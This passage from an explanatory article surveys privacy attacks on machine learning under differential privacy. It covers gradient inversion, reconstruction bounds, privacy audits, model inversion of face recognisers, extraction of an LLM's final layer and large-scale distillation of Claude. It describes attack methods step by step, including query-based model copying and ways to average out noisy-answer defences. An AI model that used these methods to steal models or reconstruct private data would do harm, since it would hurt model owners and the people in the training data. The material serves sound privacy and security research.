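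Even without noise, many networks are hard to attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested five modern image networks at their normal resolution, under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per gradient, known labels and no differential privacy. Only Swin-T leaked a partial picture, with coarse shapes and colours. Its reconstruction was almost entirely noise when the gradient came from two images instead of one.

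Small design choices greatly affected how vulnerable a network was to attack. In ordinary training, a version of ResNet-18 that rescales its internal values before each convolution was vulnerable, but a version that rescales them afterwards was not. The second version became vulnerable when its rescaling used fixed values instead of values computed from the current images.

Valadi and colleagues did not test generative models, so their results do not rule out attacks like the one by Meng and colleagues. They estimated how much prior knowledge could help by starting the search from the true image mixed with noise. For three of the five networks, which they had adapted to small images for this test, the final image was only about as good as the starting one. A generative model would then add invented details rather than recover the victim's, as with restored mosaics.

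The researchers tested one image per setting and warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they attacked successfully. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that a federated project on heart-failure patients might expose personal data through gradient inversion, and the two healthcare providers did not extend the project. It used tables of patient data, so experiments on images do not show whether the authority's concern was justified.

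Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that should leak less because participants share far fewer numbers. LoRA keeps the weights of a large pretrained network fixed and trains only small added matrices. They attacked a vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches. Earlier attacks on vision transformers often recovered the right patches but put them in the wrong places.

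Badiya and colleagues let the server choose a network design with trainable position values in every layer. The network uses these values to track where each patch belongs, and their gradients reveal those positions to the attacker. Adding them to GIAS, the GAN attack from 2021, raised its PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 on CIFAR-10, from 11.7 to 19.5 on faces and from 9.0 to 20.8 on cars. The new design also made the network slightly more accurate, so participants would have no obvious reason to object.

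Noise still stopped the attack. The best measure here is structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 for identical ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.79 without a defence to 0.31 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and to 0.03 with standard deviation 0.1. Clipping alone left it at 0.77, because clipping the gradient of a single image only shortens it, and this attack compares directions.

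Badiya and colleagues did not report epsilon for these tests. When they combined the two defences, they added noise before clipping the gradient, whereas DP-SGD clips first. Their results show that enough noise defeats the attack, but not how small the privacy budget must be to do so.

### How often could any attack succeed?

A mathematical bound can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose an attack succeeds if the image it produces is close enough to the original by some agreed measure. Let κ be the highest chance of success for someone who guesses without seeing the model or its gradients.

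Without the victim's image in the training data, the chance of success is at most κ. The inequality that limits portraits of Alice under user-level DP then limits reconstructions of a single image under record-level DP:

$$P[\text{success}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\kappa + \delta$$

With a guessing chance of 10⁻¹⁰ and an epsilon of 8, the first term is 2,981 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.4 million. Adding a delta of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound to about 1 in 97,000, so almost all of it comes from delta.

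Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved the version without delta, and a tighter one that suits Gaussian noise. For one release with noise multiplier σ, the tighter bound is

$$P[\text{success}] \le e^{-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} \,-\, \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

A single noisy gradient with a noise multiplier of 0.6 has an epsilon of about 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. For the same 10⁻¹⁰ chance of guessing correctly, the formula gives a limit of about 2 in a million, which is a fifth of the simple bound.

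The same noise protects much less against membership inference, where the attacker only has to decide whether a known image was in the training data. A random guess is right half the time, and multiplying one half by 2,981 gives a number far above 1, so the simple bound doesn't limit the attacker's success. In the worst case, the best attack on this noisy gradient would be right about 80% of the time. A large epsilon can therefore prevent reconstruction without hiding whose images were used in training.

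Balle and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct one training image from the weights of a small classifier, assuming the attacker already had every other training image. DP-SGD stopped this attack even at epsilons far too large to protect against membership inference.

In principle, epsilon can be very large and still prevent reconstruction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If an attacker knew only that the image, treated as a vector, has length at most 1, the chance of guessing it to within a distance of 0.5 would be 1 in 2^3,072. Even with an epsilon of 2,000, the attacker would have practically no chance.

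But nobody attacks images with so little knowledge. A generative model raises κ before the attacker sees any gradient, because it concentrates the guesses on realistic pictures. Other knowledge can raise κ much further. If the attacker knows that the image is one of 1,000 equally likely photographs, κ is 1 in 1,000. At an epsilon of 8, the attacker then has at most about a 75% chance of picking the right one, assuming a guarantee in which neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. If the attacker knows everything about a photograph except whether the woman in it wears glasses, κ is already 1 in 2. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that a figure for reconstruction risk means little without this baseline.

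*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes and Mahloujifar, 2023) derives a limit on reconstruction success specifically for DP-SGD. It also presents an attack whose success closely matches that limit, so the limit can't be lowered much further. The paper also finds that two sets of DP-SGD settings with the same epsilon and delta can have very different reconstruction risks, because each epsilon and delta pair is only one point on a privacy curve, and two training runs can share that point but differ elsewhere on the curve.

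Schwethelm and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic for practical use because it assumes an attacker who has a list of candidate images that includes the true one. They consider the bounds by Ziller and colleagues too optimistic because they assume an attacker who knows nothing about images. An attacker with a diffusion model falls between these two.

### Pixels and privacy-sensitive features

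Bourne and Allison (2026) address this middle case in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. Their attacker sees every noisy version of the weights, knows all the other training images, and knows exactly how common each kind of image is in the population. No generative model could supply more general knowledge than that. They bound the average error of the reconstruction rather than the chance of success.

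The number of bits of information that training can reveal about one image depends only on the sampling rates and noise multipliers, so a trainer can calculate it in advance. In one example, a single noisy gradient with an epsilon of 8 can reveal at most 2 bits. Whether an image was in the training set is at most 1 bit of information, while the image itself usually contains thousands.

They then estimate the entropy h, a measure of how unpredictable the images are. If m is the number of values in an image and γ the number of leaked bits, the total squared error of any reconstruction is, on average, at least about

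$$\frac{m}{2\pi e}\; 2^{\,2(h-\gamma)/m}$$

The entropy of a whole image is hard to estimate from a limited sample, so Bourne and Allison split the image into small blocks. They assume that the full leakage could apply to every block, which makes the bound conservative.

They report the result as a ratio between the smallest possible error and the error of guessing the average image every time. A ratio of 1 means the training reveals nothing useful. At an epsilon of 8, the ratio for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four datasets, so no attack could beat the average image by more than about 3.3 decibels on average. Without noise, Meng and colleagues' reconstructions of faces probably beat it by more than 25 decibels.

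For faces, the ratio was still 0.51 at an epsilon of 16. At that setting the classifier reached 96.1% accuracy, one percentage point below the version trained without differential privacy. If the only aim is to prevent accurate reconstruction, training may need much less noise than a strict epsilon requires.

Pixel error is a poor measure of some harms, because a reconstruction can get the background wrong and still show a readable number plate. Bourne and Allison therefore let the analyst choose what to measure, such as one region of the image, the image's coarse shapes, or the features that a neural network extracts from it. This choice changes only the entropy and the error of the best guess, not the number of leaked bits. For LPIPS, which uses such features and is meant to match how similar two pictures look to people, the ratio for faces at an epsilon of 16 was 0.59.

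These limits apply to the average error over the population. The average error stayed above the limit in every test, but an attacker could still reconstruct some people's images more accurately than the limit suggests. The limit also doesn't account for specific knowledge about the victim. An attacker who already has another photograph of the same person starts with a much better guess than the average face.

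## What does a finished model trained with noise still reveal about its data?

Many people who obtain a model see only its final weights or its predictions, not the gradients used to train it. If the trainer used DP-SGD with a small epsilon, neither the weights nor the predictions reveal much about whether a particular photograph was in the training data. Both can still reveal what a class looks like, which matters most when all the photographs in a class show the same person.

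### From an attack to a measured epsilon

Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so no analysis of privately trained weights can weaken the guarantee for a record. An attacker with the weights can also compute the model's predictions, so an attacker who sees only the predictions can't do better.

Researchers measure how much models leak in practice by attacking them. The usual attack is membership inference, in which the attacker has a record and tries to decide whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that a record was in the data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, because loss is usually lower on examples the model trained on.

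Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker answers "present" when the record was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often they do so when it was not. The definition of DP holds for every set of outputs, including the set of models that would lead this attacker to answer "present". For that set it becomes

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

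The models that lead to the answer "absent" give a second limit:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}}$$

A privacy audit attacks the model to measure a lower bound on the true epsilon. If the measured value exceeds the proven one, the proof or the code contains an error. If it is lower, either the model leaks less than the proof allows or the attack was too weak to find the leak.

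*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with photographs from CIFAR-10 and a proven epsilon of 4. The attacker had a true positive rate of 0.017 and a false positive rate of 0.002, a ratio of 8.5, whose natural logarithm is about 2.1. But these rates come from very few correct and incorrect flags. If each rate is based on 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence limits allow a true positive rate as low as 0.0099 and a false positive rate as high as 0.0072. The logarithm of that ratio is only about 0.32, close to the 0.31 the paper reports.

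The number of trials also limits how large an epsilon an audit can establish. With 1,000 trials, the limit is 5.60, even if the attacker is right every time.

### How strong does the attacker have to be?

Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers, each with more power than the one before. The table shows results for five of them:

| What the attacker adds to the training | What the attacker sees | Measured epsilon | Proven epsilon |
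|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph | Predictions of the final model | 0.31 | 4 |
| A specially designed example | Every version of the weights | 0.25 | 2 |
| A new designed example at each step | Every version of the weights | 0.37 | 2 |
| A gradient of the attacker's choice | Every version of the weights | 0.3 | 1 |
| The same, in a dataset built for the attack | Every version of the weights | 3.6 | 4 |

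The second and third rows are for a dataset of shopping records, so they are not directly comparable with the first. The remaining attacker added a designed example but saw only the final model. This attack worked better than adding an ordinary photograph, and letting the attacker see every version of the weights improved it only slightly.

Only the last attacker came close to the proven epsilon. In its dataset, the untrained network already labels every ordinary example correctly, so those examples produce almost no gradient that could hide the planted one. Nasr and colleagues also set the step size to zero, so the run does not produce a useful model. No hospital would train this way, but the guarantee has to cover this case. A proof therefore cannot lower epsilon for DP-SGD much further without new assumptions about the attacker or the data.

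Some researchers had trained models with an epsilon of 100,000, hoping that real attackers would learn far less than this limit allows. The first row partly supports this hope, but a stronger attack might learn more. Federated learning also gives attackers some of the powers in the lower rows, since a participant sees successive versions of the weights and can send the server an artificial update.

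### Audits that see only the final model

*It's Our Loss* (2024) reports that most audits of final models found much less leakage than the proven epsilon allows, but one found nearly as much. A trainer therefore can't assume that keeping a model's earlier versions secret makes the final one much more private.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, from August 2026, describes a method meant to lower the measured epsilon without weakening the proof. The trainer repeatedly scores the training examples and drops the most unusual ones in each class, which are those whose gradients have the largest single entry. Each score depends only on the example and on the model, which is already private, so the proven epsilon stays the same.

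For each audit, the researchers trained 400 models, half of them with a planted image. The proven epsilon was 10 throughout:

| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the network | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Pattern that hardly varies in the real data | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

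Filtering usually lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But the audit looks for planted images, which are unusual by design, so the filter tends to remove them. A measured epsilon of 0 means these tests detected no leakage, but the guarantee is still only an epsilon of 10. The paper acknowledges that the true epsilon may be lower than the proven bound, or that the field needs better tests. Its measured values also rely on statistical shortcuts that can make them too high.

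An earlier defence, HAMP, shows that a reassuring test result can be misleading. HAMP has no formal guarantee and hides how confident a model is in its answers. A later attack checked only whether the model still gave the right label for 18 shifted or mirrored versions of an image. It identified 28.5% of the planted training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the first formula, that implies an epsilon of at least 5.6, before allowing for chance. The same attack identified 0.95% when the model used the new filter without DP, which implies an epsilon of at least about 2.3.

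### Auditing with a single training run

Training hundreds of copies of a large model is too expensive for most organisations. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, plant many examples in one model instead:

1. The auditor prepares several thousand examples and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The trainer trains the model once.
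3. The auditor scores every example by how strongly the model seems to have learned from it.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring examples were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

If delta is negligible, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 98.2% at an epsilon of 4. Exceeding this limit by more than chance can explain would show that the true epsilon is larger than claimed.

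On CIFAR-10, this method measured epsilons of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models with proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The 5,000 planted examples lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% at an epsilon of 8. The auditor in these tests could plant artificial gradients and see every version of the weights. When the auditor could plant only real images and see only the final model, the measured values were much lower, especially if the training data contained many other images.

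Even an attack that guesses well can establish only a low value of epsilon. In one simulation, 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were correct and the true epsilon was 4.38, but the method could establish only that epsilon was at least 2.675. The calculation has to allow for a rare failure that exposes many records at once, although ordinary Gaussian noise does not fail that way.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that the one-run method appears unable to get arbitrarily close to the true epsilon for some algorithms, whereas the older method can with enough runs and the right pair of datasets. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a better attack raised the measured epsilon values on CIFAR-10 by up to three times in some settings. When a company reports a low epsilon from one run, the value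 may therefore be low because the attack was weak.

### Drawing a face from a face recogniser

Model inversion reconstructs typical inputs of a class from a trained model. Unlike the insider in the GAN attack on joint training, the attacker does not need to take part in training. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) used a two-stage attack to get the first convincing results from deep networks.

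First, the attacker trains a GAN on public photographs, which don't have to include anyone from the private data. The generator learns what faces look like in general. An extra term in its training rewards it for producing faces that the target network can tell apart.

Next, the attacker chooses a person y from the model's list of labels and searches for the generator input z that solves

$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z}\; -D(G(z)) \;-\; \lambda \log p_y(G(z))$$

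D is the GAN's discriminator, which gives higher scores to realistic images, and p_y is the probability that the target model assigns to person y. With λ = 100, the attacker searches for a realistic face that the model classifies as y. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients for this search.

Zhang and colleagues attacked face recognisers built from 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities. They counted an attack as successful if a separate recognition network identified the reconstructed face as the right person:

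| Target network | Correct person | Correct person among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 46% | 76% |

Random guessing would score 0.1% and 0.5%. An older attack that adjusted pixels directly never produced the right person as its first match. A generator that used only the public photographs also scored zero, so the identity must have come from the model. If the attacker already had a blurred photograph of the person, the success rate against face.evoLVe rose to 51%, compared with 6% for deblurring without the model.

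More accurate recognisers were generally easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the more a model relies on a sensitive feature for its predictions, the more it leaks about that feature, as they measure leakage.

The percentages may be too high. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups and found that many reconstructions counted as successes do not look like the target. They contain patterns that cause both the attacked model and the network used for scoring to misidentify them as the target. The scoring network has usually been trained on the same private data as the model. Zhang and colleagues scored their attack with a network of this kind.

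Later attacks are designed to produce more than one good picture per person. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also uses a GAN trained on public images, but searches for a varied set of pictures that covers the whole class. The paper reports more accurate and realistic results on faces and chest X-rays.

### Does training with DP prevent inversion?

Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to train a useful face recogniser with DP, so they tested the defence on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a small network on the digits 0 to 4 with DP-SGD, at epsilons of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. The attacker trained a GAN on the digits 5 to 9, then had to fill in the blacked-out centres of private images.

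At every epsilon, the attack did better than filling the gap from public images alone. It even became more successful when epsilon fell from 0.98 to 0.10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning less about individual images may help a model learn the general features of a class. But they also trained the model at epsilon 0.10 with a step size ten times smaller, so the extra noise may not be the cause.

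They conclude that DP in its standard form is "of little avail" against their attack. That describes this test fairly, but it doesn't mean that DP failed. At an epsilon of 0.10, if an image was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, nobody could correctly guess which more than about 52.5% of the time. The attack counted as a success when another network recognised the completed digit as the right one. By the standard of Melis and colleagues, a completed 3 that merely looks like other 3s is not a breach.

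Audits and inversion experiments give consistent results. Audits test whether adding one record detectably changes the model, which DP limits, while inversion recovers what many records have in common, which DP allows a model to learn. More generally, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Attacks and Defenses in Differentially Private Deep Learning* that an attacker may use correlations to infer sensitive facts without contradicting the DP guarantee.

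The evidence is less clear for faces. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a face classifier that returns only a label. They made small changes to an image and watched when the label changed. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against the unprotected model. DP-SGD lowered the success rate to 44% with the classifier still 97.3% accurate, and to 17% when accuracy had fallen to 61.7%.

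The noise multipliers in that test were between 0.01 and 0.05. Even at 0.05, a single noisy gradient that includes a photograph has an epsilon of about 280. The defence therefore gave practically no formal guarantee, and the attack may have become harder mainly because the model recognised people less well. Neither paper tests inversion on an accurate face recogniser with a single-digit epsilon.

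Jin and colleagues' own defence adds noise when someone uses the model. It classifies many noisy copies of the submitted image and combines the answers, which hides the small changes in output that the attack relies on. This lowered the attack's success rate to 21% with 98.4% model accuracy, and to 4% at the defence's strongest setting. But it works only while the owner controls access to the model, because anyone with the weights can leave out the noise.

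### When one person is the whole class

The celebrity dataset had about 27 training photographs per person on average. By group privacy, if delta is negligible, a record-level epsilon of 0.1 becomes 2.7 for a person with 27 photographs, and an epsilon of 1 becomes 27.

In the earlier example of Alice, an attacker could draw her portrait by luck once in a million attempts. If the data included 27 photographs of her, a record-level epsilon of 0.1 would limit the success rate to about 15 in a million, but an epsilon of 1 would not limit it at all.

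If each person contributed their own photographs, user-level differential privacy would again strictly limit what the model reveals about them, but the model would then hardly recognise the people it was trained on.

Many face recognition systems avoid this conflict by learning to compare faces in general. They convert each new photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and check whether two embeddings are close. *DiffMI* (2025) uses a diffusion model to turn an exposed embedding back into a face. It argues that a system accurate enough to recognise a person must be invertible, because an image that matches the person's embedding has to resemble them. The 2025 reassessment of inversion attacks gives some reason to doubt this, since the network can wrongly match an image that does not look like the person. In either case, noise during training would offer little protection, because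 the guarantee does not cover photographs that people submit later.

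## Why does this noise leave the model itself exposed, and what would protect it?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a trained model, but not who can get the model. A hospital that trains a network with DP-SGD and wants to keep it to itself needs separate protection, such as encryption, sealed hardware or control over who can use it. None of these fully protects the model, because anyone who can query it can often train a copy on its answers.

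### A secret with an epsilon of zero

DP assumes that the attacker has the output. Suppose a program ignores the patient records and prints a company's secret source code. Its output is the same for every dataset, so it reveals nothing about the patients and satisfies DP with an epsilon of 0, the strongest guarantee, even though it exposes the company's code.

The noise doesn't make a stolen copy of the model less accurate than the original. It enters the weights during training, so a thief gets the same weights the owner uses.

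The researchers who brought DP into deep learning expected other people to have the weights. Shokri and Shmatikov wanted each participant to have a network it could use independently, without revealing its inputs to anyone. They treated methods for keeping a model private, such as computing on encrypted data, as separate work. They also objected that companies own the models they build from users' collective data, so sharing the model was part of the purpose.

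Abadi and colleagues considered models stored on phones, which answer quickly, use little power and don't need to send the user's data to a server. But anyone with the phone can examine the model's weights, so the researchers designed a privacy guarantee that would hold even if the weights were "exposed to hostile inspection".

The table shows who sees what in the main schemes:

| Scheme | Original data | Exact gradients or updates | Trained weights |
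|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD by a trusted trainer | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer, and anyone the trainer gives them to |
| 2015 protocol with noise | Each participant sees its own | Each participant sees its own | Server and all participants |
| Federated learning, noise added by the server | Each participant sees its own | Server sees everyone's | Server and all participants |
| Federated learning, noise added under secure aggregation | Each participant sees its own | Each participant sees its own | Server and all participants |
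| Noised images sent to a service for training | Owner of the images | Nobody, as the service has only noised images | Service |

Noise and secure aggregation change the middle columns, but in every row the weights still go to whoever runs or takes part in the training.

Users can also add noise to the inputs they send to a finished model, which makes its answers less accurate. Li (2024), in *Recovering Utility in LDP Schemes by Training with Noise^2*, recovers some of the lost accuracy by training a local model on many of the noisy answers. The inputs stay private, but the user ends up with a model that has learned from the service's model, which is very close to what a model thief does.

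### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model, wholly or in part, by querying it. Tramèr and others introduced the attack in 2016. It is easiest against logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability p:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\cdot x+b$$

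Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. Suppose the model has two inputs, with secret weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. The input (0, 0) returns a probability of 0.622, whose log-odds are 0.5, so the constant is 0.5. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, or log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, or log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker has now copied the model exactly with three queries. If the owner trained the model with DP-SGD, the attacker gets the noisy weights just as easily.

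Extracting a model with 113 inputs would take 114 such queries. Returning only the label makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them to find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Ten queries locate a boundary point to within about a thousandth of the starting distance between the two inputs. For a linear model with 113 inputs, 113 such points are enough, or about 1,100 queries.

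Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Researchers have extracted small networks of a particular type almost perfectly, but their methods don't scale to commercial language models. One reason is that a language model takes tokens (words or word fragments) as input, and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount to see how the output changes.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to copy one layer. A language model ends by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, h is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. All the lists of 32,000 scores are therefore mixtures of the same 8,192 columns. The attack uses this as follows:

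1. The attacker sends more than h different prompts and records the full list of scores for each.
2. They put the lists into a table and count how many of them are independent. This number is h.
3. They apply a standard matrix decomposition to the table, which gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

Nobody can determine that last matrix completely from the outputs, because changes in the earlier layers could cancel out a change to it. On an open model with an h of 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, as expected. On GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

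Commercial services don't reveal every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could read all the scores in small groups by raising a few tokens at a time into the visible list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they extracted only the hidden dimension, h, for under $200, and estimated that the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

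The final layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attack shows that outsiders can recover exact weights from a commercial service, but it doesn't produce a working copy of the model.

A thief can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model to imitate its answers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) did this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search. It puts the cost of collecting the answers at about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for one from Cohere. Cohere's was easier to copy, probably because it is a variant of BERT, a public model that the thief could also start from.

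### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

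A later campaign was much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one of its distillation cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable or Mythos class.

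In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six Chinese companies and puts the total they extracted at billions of tokens since late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxy services, and switched routes when one stopped working. They also collected the models' written reasoning, which is more useful for training than final answers alone.

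Some of the details are doubtful. The warning lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later. The accusations also come from a competitor and from a government that treats the matter as a threat to American leadership. And a count of exchanges doesn't show how much of a rival model's ability came from them. Still, the reported traffic is large enough to leave little doubt that access to answers can be valuable to someone building a competing model.

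Training the original models with DP would not have prevented any of this, because distillation works when the answers are useful, and DP training is meant to keep them useful. It would have protected the people in the original training data. Distilling a model only from the outputs of DP-trained models is post-processing, so the distilled model has the same guarantee.

The companies have other defences. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign would have left about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three campaigns from February combined. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop,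 but buying other people's conversations with a model remains hard to prevent.

### Could noisy answers hide the model?

Noise can protect a model if it is added to the model's answers instead of its training. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed adding noise only to answers for queries near the decision boundary, because those queries are the most useful to an attacker. They developed the idea further in a longer paper, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*.

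For a model with two labels, their method handles each query as follows:

1. If someone has sent exactly the same query before, the service returns the same answer as last time.
2. Otherwise, the service moves each input value up and down by a distance Δ, one at a time, and checks whether the label changes.
3. If the label never changes, the query is far from the boundary, and the user gets the true label.
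4. If it changes at least once, the query lies in the sensitive zone. The service then returns the true label with the probability below, and the wrong one otherwise.

$$P[\text{true label}] = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At an epsilon of 0.01, the setting in most of the tests, the user gets the true label 53.5% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. This rises to 78% at an epsilon of 0.64.

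The guarantee concerns pairs of queries in the zone. If an attacker starts out thinking that two such queries are equally likely to have the same true label or different ones, seeing both noisy answers can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. This ε does not cover training records, so even at ε = 0.01 the method gives no privacy guarantee to the people in a service's training data.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on small models, such as one that separates poisonous from edible mushrooms and one that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. They attacked each model with the midpoint search and measured how often the copy agreed with the original. The defence lowered agreement by up to 12 percentage points, but by only 5 or 6 points for the most complicated models. In one case the attacker had needed 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90% to 97%, and the defence cancelled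 that gain.

In that case the service gave ordinary users the wrong label for 11% of their queries, and in most of the other tests it altered 10 to 20% of their answers. Nobody should use a mushroom identifier designed to change one answer in ten, and a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time may be good enough for someone stealing the model.

Epsilon mattered less than the size of the zone. Lowering epsilon from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced agreement by at most 4 points, while widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced it by up to 12. A second version of the method has no fixed zone and adds more noise the closer a query is to the boundary. With about the same share of correct answers, it protected the models somewhat better, especially against attackers with fewer than 5,000 queries.

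### Averaging the noise away

Adding noise to a model's answers protects it less when an attacker can repeat the same query. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, combined repeated queries with the equation-solving attack on linear models. The attacker sends each of the n + 1 queries many times, averages the answers, and solves the equations using the averages. Averaging 100 answers makes the noise 10 times smaller. To avoid wasting queries, the attacker starts with two repetitions and keeps doubling the number until the average is precise enough.

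Zheng and colleagues' first step prevents the simplest form of the repeated-query attack, because an identical query always gets the same answer. This step explains why two surveys describe the outcome differently. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that the repeated-query attack broke the defence, while *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) says it fails without stored answers.

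Storing answers is not enough because an attacker can change the query slightly each time. Almost all of these variants lie on the same side of the boundary, and each gets fresh noise. At an epsilon of 0.01, a majority vote over about 800 variants gives the true label roughly 98% of the time. At an epsilon of 0.64, nine variants give similar reliability.

An attacker may be able to locate the boundary without finding the true labels. Nearby queries all get the same answer outside the zone, but get a nearly even mixture of answers inside it. The answers to ten neighbouring queries inside the zone would all agree only about once in 400 attempts. The attacker can therefore move along a line and note where the answers start and stop disagreeing. If the boundary is fairly flat there, it lies halfway between those two points.

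Zheng and colleagues write that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone no matter how many queries they send. Their guarantee doesn't support this, because it covers only two queries at a time and the privacy losses from further queries add up. The midpoint search in their main experiments came from earlier work and doesn't average out the noise.

Yan and colleagues propose increasing the noise as an attack progresses. A monitor estimates how much each user's queries have revealed about the model, and the service lowers epsilon as that estimate rises. This makes the answers worse for honest customers who ask a lot of questions. An attacker can also spread the queries over thousands of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns. Monitoring all users together would catch this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it causes many false alarms and could shut down the service.

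With any such method, a strict guarantee for the model would make the service useless, because its answers would barely depend on which model it uses. Suppose the owner wants a total epsilon of 10 over 10,000 yes-or-no answers. Under basic composition, each answer gets an epsilon of 0.001 and would be right 50.02% of the time. Better accounting raises this only to about 50.4%.

Companies can add noise only to the answers they give suspected distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering these answers, which leaves other users' answers unchanged if the suspicion is right. The approach has no formal guarantee, and the agencies report that some distillers already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

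### Computing with a hidden model

Encryption and sealed hardware address a different threat. They let someone run a model on a computer without revealing the weights to the computer's operator. Four such methods are in common use or under study.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. Anyone with the key can decrypt the result, which is roughly what the same calculation on the original numbers would have given. A model owner can encrypt the weights and rent a cloud server to do the calculations. Alternatively, the owner can run an unencrypted model on inputs that the user has encrypted, so the user never sees the weights and the owner never sees the inputs.

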